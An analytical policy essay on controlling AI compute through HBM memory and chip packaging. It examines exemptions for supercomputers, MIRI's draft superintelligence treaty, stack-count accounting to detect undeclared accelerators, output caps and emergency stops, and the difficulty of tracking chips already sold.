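Sparing routers and FPGAs should be fairly simple. A router chip can't train a language model, and an FPGA with 32 gigabytes of HBM is a poor substitute for an accelerator. The main risk is that someone removes the memory, as smugglers in China have done with other chips. Regulators could compare the number of HBM stacks each company received with the number in the products it sold, and check that the customers were real. The US export rule doesn't cover most of these products because it excludes chips that combine HBM with logic, but it doesn't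 give regulators these counts.

Scientific computers are harder to exempt, because many are also good AI computers. An MI300A has about the same 16-bit speed as an H100, and El Capitan has more than 44,000 MI300As. At 40% of peak speed, it could in principle perform the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run in a little over two months. The run would probably take longer, because El Capitan's network and software are less suited for training than an AI company's.

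Fugaku has more HBM stacks than El Capitan but would need almost four years for the same run, because its A64FX processors are CPUs with modest arithmetic speed. Researchers have trained a language model on part of Fugaku, but it had only 13 billion parameters. An exemption could therefore let laboratories freely buy HBM processors whose low-precision arithmetic is slow enough. That would suit machines like Fugaku and the HBM servers at Los Alamos better than the GPU machines that most large centres now want.

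Nvidia and AMD could make science chips without fast low-precision circuits, but scientists who adopted the Ozaki method would need those circuits. Many scientists also want to use AI in their research. Nvidia announced the Rubin HPC with tools for adapting a language model to scientific work, and it expects AI agents to run simulations on the chip. An exemption for "science" would cover a biology laboratory training its own large model.

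Even two percent of the HBM made in 2025 would be enough for at least 160,000 Rubin GPUs. If a government diverted just a quarter of its exempt machines to a secret AI project, it could have one of the larger training clusters in the world. Limiting how much exempt HBM each site could hold would reduce this danger, but it would also rule out the largest scientific machines.

Inspectors could check how a laboratory uses its computer. Supercomputing centres already record who runs each job, on how many nodes and for how long. A job's length is not enough to identify AI training, since Los Alamos runs simulations on thousands of nodes for months at a time. Counters inside the processors could measure how much low-precision arithmetic each job performed, and inspectors could ask about any job above a threshold. El Capitan would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a week of full-time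 training. Simulations that used the Ozaki method would also exceed the threshold, so inspectors would sometimes need to examine the program itself.

Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors check their most sensitive machines. El Capitan mainly runs classified work for the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, while its smaller sister system, Tuolumne, is open to unclassified research, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. Inspectors from another country might be able to read Tuolumne's job records but would have little chance of seeing El Capitan's. The simplest answer is to give no exemption to a computer that inspectors can't examine, and to count its HBM against the country's AI quota. El Capitan would use as much of the quota as about 20,000 Rubins, which the United States could easily absorb. A country with a small quota and a large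 weapons laboratory would find the rule much harder to accept.

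## Draft international agreements and the role of these inputs

Most published plans for an international limit on AI count finished accelerators. They treat HBM and packaging as production stages for inspectors to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight plans lists no separate quota for either. The most detailed text is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

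### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the paper.

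Inspectors can't enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. The draft would therefore put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

*10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 7 days*

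*10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 2 years*

A cluster also needs monitoring if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The threshold applies to any kind of accelerator memory, so two of Qualcomm's AI200 cards, with 1,536 gigabytes of phone memory between them, would exceed it.

The memory limit is meant to stop people from splitting a large training run among many small clusters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of at most 80 billion parameters. Training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, would take at least nine such clusters exchanging data over slow links. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters if this kind of distributed training improves.

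The limit does little to stop people from running large models. At four bits per parameter, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model takes up about 800 gigabytes, so it would fit in an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want people to keep using existing models.

Inspectors would track new chips from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies, through packaging, testing and assembly, to a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The coalition's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. The draft gives no figure, but the limit should leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly.

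Scher and colleagues measure clusters mainly by arithmetic speed because they consider it more important than HBM for training. Their draft agreement would also let the coalition restrict the memory bandwidth of monitored chips, as one way to prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. That could backfire, because running a model depends more on memory bandwidth than training one does. The draft's other options, such as slowing the arithmetic or the links between chips, make more sense.

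### Effects on general computing

The draft's broadest restriction is on chips unrelated to AI. It defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in almost all current phones and PCs. Coalition members could trade these chips freely with each other but would need the coalition's authorisation to sell them to anyone outside. The article makes no exception for chips inside finished products, so a country that stayed out might need permission to import phones. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one restricts exports of non-AI chips.

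Scher and colleagues intend chip access as a reward for joining the agreement. The restriction would also stop outsiders from building AI clusters out of consumer hardware. By their figures, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days. A few thousand gaming cards might, in theory, match that computing power.

A narrower restriction could name HBM instead. Under the draft's definitions, HBM seems to be neither an AI chip nor chipmaking equipment, so the clause on non-AI chips may be the only one that would keep outsiders from getting it. The coalition could replace that clause with a ban on exporting HBM above the US density threshold and processors above a certain arithmetic speed. Phones and laptops could then be exported freely. Gaming cards would remain a problem, because a speed limit high enough to allow them would let outsiders buy thousands of them.

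Inside the coalition, the draft would affect some computers not used for AI. It lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring, though it allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites. A film studio with 41 RTX 5090 gaming cards would have 1,312 gigabytes of graphics memory, just over the limit. The studio might have to register them, depending on the definition of an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to an annex. Monitoring would inconvenience the studio and supercomputing centres, but unlike an HBM quota, it would not deprive them of hardware.

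### Are there few enough plants to watch?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure monitored chips are used within the rules. They think governments could control new chips today because so few companies make HBM or package accelerators. Inspectors could track every new accelerator, and if that failed, governments could stop production.

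The list of companies must now also include CXMT, Intel and several packaging contractors. Inspectors would need access to about a dozen memory and packaging companies, some with several plants. That still looks manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, which would make it hard for a cheating state to set up a secret supply chain quickly.

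But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether control is technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also take much of their control system from Scher and colleagues, so their optimism is not independent support for the MIRI draft.

They limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs and CPUs to later research. This spares general computing for now, but they expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let people use consumer GPUs to break an agreement. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year and the coalition lowered its 16-H100 limit to match, the limit after four years would be a fifth of an H100, roughly the speed of one top gaming card.

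Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers, so they propose restricting research into better AI algorithms, which would allow the limit to stay high enough to leave consumers alone. People who object to restricting research would have to accept either more monitoring or a weaker agreement.

### Counting stacks to check declarations

HBM can also help inspectors check whether companies are declaring all the accelerators they make. The memory maker knows how many stacks it delivered, and the packaging company declares how many accelerators it produced. The two figures should agree:

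*accelerators = (stacks delivered − stacks in storage) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator*

Suppose a new packaging plant receives 10 million stacks in its first year and has 400,000 in storage at the end. It makes accelerators with eight stacks each, as in Epoch AI's example of Nvidia's Blackwell, and 96% of its packages work. It should have produced 1,152,000 accelerators. If it declares 1,100,000, then 52,000 are missing. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in three months.

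A plant could hide accelerators by overstating its failures. If it claimed a yield of 92%, the formula would give 1,104,000 accelerators, and the plant could leave 48,000 working ones unreported. Inspectors could catch this by counting the failed packages, which still contain their memory. The plant would need 96,000 of them to support its claim but would have only 48,000. Plants would therefore have to keep their scrap until inspectors had counted it.

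Inspectors also need to know which models the plant made. IFP, a US think tank, calculates that the 600,000 memory stacks in 100,000 of Nvidia's H200s could instead go into about 75,000 B200s, which would provide 1.7 times as much processing performance. A plant that declared H200s but made B200s would pass a simple stack count while understating the performance of the chips it made.

Estimates from public information have the same difficulty. To calculate how much HBM bandwidth Nvidia had shipped, Epoch AI had to estimate what share of Nvidia's Hopper chips were H200s, using a typical production curve and six pieces of evidence. Inspectors with access to the packaging plant could look at its records instead. They would also need delivery figures from the memory makers. Epoch AI calculates HBM from the number of chips, and if inspectors did the same with declared chips, they couldn't use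 the result to check the declaration.

The number of packages can also be checked against the number of logic dies. Each Blackwell package has two, so the 1.2 million packages in the example would need 2.4 million dies. Anyone hiding some of the output would have to falsify records at the foundry and the memory maker as well as the packaging plant.

This kind of accounting would catch large diversions but miss small ones. At 2025 volumes, a 1% error could hide about 125,000 accelerators. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, someone could break the draft's training ban in 117 days with just 100 H100s, which contain 500 HBM stacks. To detect a diversion that small, the coalition would have to give every stack a serial number and trace it, or depend on informants. The count would also miss accelerators without HBM.

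Nuclear inspectors already use similar accounting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a system in which chip factories would report their stocks of AI chips and chipmaking machines, while inspectors monitored the exits. Scher and colleagues point to a 1987 missile treaty under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a factory. But those inspectors only had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A worker could carry dozens of HBM stacks out in a coat pocket, so checking records and scrap matters more than monitoring the exits.

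Counting stacks needs no new technology because memory makers and packaging companies already keep delivery records. Many proposals instead rely on security features inside the chips, but Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers have barely examined most of the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals invoke. Under a stack count, makers of routers and radar equipment would have some extra paperwork but could buy as much HBM as before.

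### A cap or an emergency stop

Governments could use the same inspectors to cap output or to stop it in an emergency.

| Use of HBM or CoWoS | Effect on the supply of accelerators | Effect on other buyers of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Count | None, unless it exposes cheating | Paperwork |
| Cap | Slows growth from about two months after it starts | Shortages, unless they have a reserved supply |
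| Emergency stop | Ends new supply after about two months | No new supply until it is lifted |

If all the CoWoS lines closed, finished accelerators would keep coming out for about eight weeks, because that many weeks' worth are already past the packaging stage. At Nvidia's expected 2026 output, equivalent to about 440,000 H100s a week, that is the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100s. Stopping the logic wafers instead would take sixteen weeks to end output and let through twice as many. Stopping HBM deliveries would take at least as long as closing the packaging lines, because the packaging plants could first use up the stacks they had in storage.

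In an emergency, governments would do better to hold finished accelerators at the factory and cut power to data centres than to close packaging lines. Closing the lines would still be useful in a longer halt, because it would prevent a large stock of accelerators from building up.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. According to the paper, the technology for verifying that a chip factory has shut down is ready, but inspections to enforce a maximum output still need significant work. Satellites and electricity records can show that a whole factory is idle. They would be less helpful if only the HBM or CoWoS lines had stopped and the rest of the site was still supplying phone and PC makers. Sparing general computing would therefore require inspectors inside the plants.

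The same paper suggests that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without controls on existing chips or research. That seems too optimistic. The paper projects that AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, they would provide the same gain in just over four years without new chips. All three authors also worked on the MIRI draft, which does restrict research.

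A cap on output has another weakness if the production lines remain in place. Scher and colleagues want annual limits partly to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement and tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it. TSMC's CoWoS lines should be able to package 840,000 to 2.1 million accelerators a month by the end of 2026, at 7 to 15 per wafer. A state that controlled idle lines with that capacity, and had enough dies and memory, could quickly undo years of restraint. To prevent this, a treaty would have to limit the number of packaging and stacking lines as well as their output.

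The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and to hand over or disable its AI clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year. A government determined to leave might refuse. A year would also be long enough to order and install new packaging tools.

### Why not just limit finished accelerators?

For countries that cooperate, a limit on finished accelerators would be better than a cap on inputs. If inspectors are already inside the packaging plants, they can count the accelerators themselves. Such a limit would be more direct than one on HBM and at least as narrow. It could cover chips that use graphics or phone memory while exempting routers and programmable chips. Designers also couldn't get around it by using fewer stacks per chip, as they could with an HBM quota.

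Restricting HBM is more useful against countries that don't join the agreement. If China stayed out, nobody could make Huawei accept a limit on accelerators, but South Korea could still refuse to sell it memory, which Patel and colleagues identified as Huawei's bottleneck. The coalition could also withhold parts to enforce the draft's rule that plants must stop production if inspectors can't track them, even at plants outside its borders, where it has no authority. This will become less effective as CXMT improves. Barnett recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections.

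Controls on inputs can also expose cheating inside the coalition. A company might declare logic dies as scrap, then package them at a secret site. It would still need HBM stacks for most accelerator designs, and missing stacks could reveal the site before any accelerators left it. Stack counts could also expose a company that declared an accelerator as a network chip, since an order for eight stacks per router chip would look suspicious.

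Stockpiles are another reason to monitor the inputs. A country could obey a limit on finished accelerators while stockpiling dies and HBM, then package them all after leaving the agreement. Eight million stacks would supply a million accelerators, before packaging losses. The draft calls for monitoring HBM production but sets no limit on how much HBM a country can store. Capping stocks at a few months' normal use would close this gap without reducing anyone's regular supply.

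### Existing chips

Limits on HBM or packaging don't affect the accelerators that companies already have. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. These would remain in service for years after production stopped. If output had doubled every year and each accelerator lasted five years, 77% of the original accelerators would still be working three years into a complete halt, because most would have been fairly new when it began.

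An agreement meant only to slow growth could work despite this, but preventing dangerous training would require finding the existing chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of these too, but think around a million could remain unaccounted for. That is about thirty times the number of H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months.

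Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. That works well for new chips, but Barnett considers it much harder for chips already sold.

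Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites, with inspectors monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, 1,000 within ten days and 100 within a hundred days. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take about two years. This conflicts with their draft agreement, which gives countries 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. Two years seems more realistic, particularly since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

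The draft tries to stop people from reusing parts. It treats broken accelerators as working ones until officials certify that they have been destroyed, and it bans selling salvaged components without permission. These precautions are sensible because smugglers in China already remove HBM from processors. But the register covers only the AI chips in large clusters, not loose memory. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei still had more than two million HBM stacks stockpiled at the start of 2026. A treaty that counted HBM only as it left the factory would miss any of those stacks that remained.
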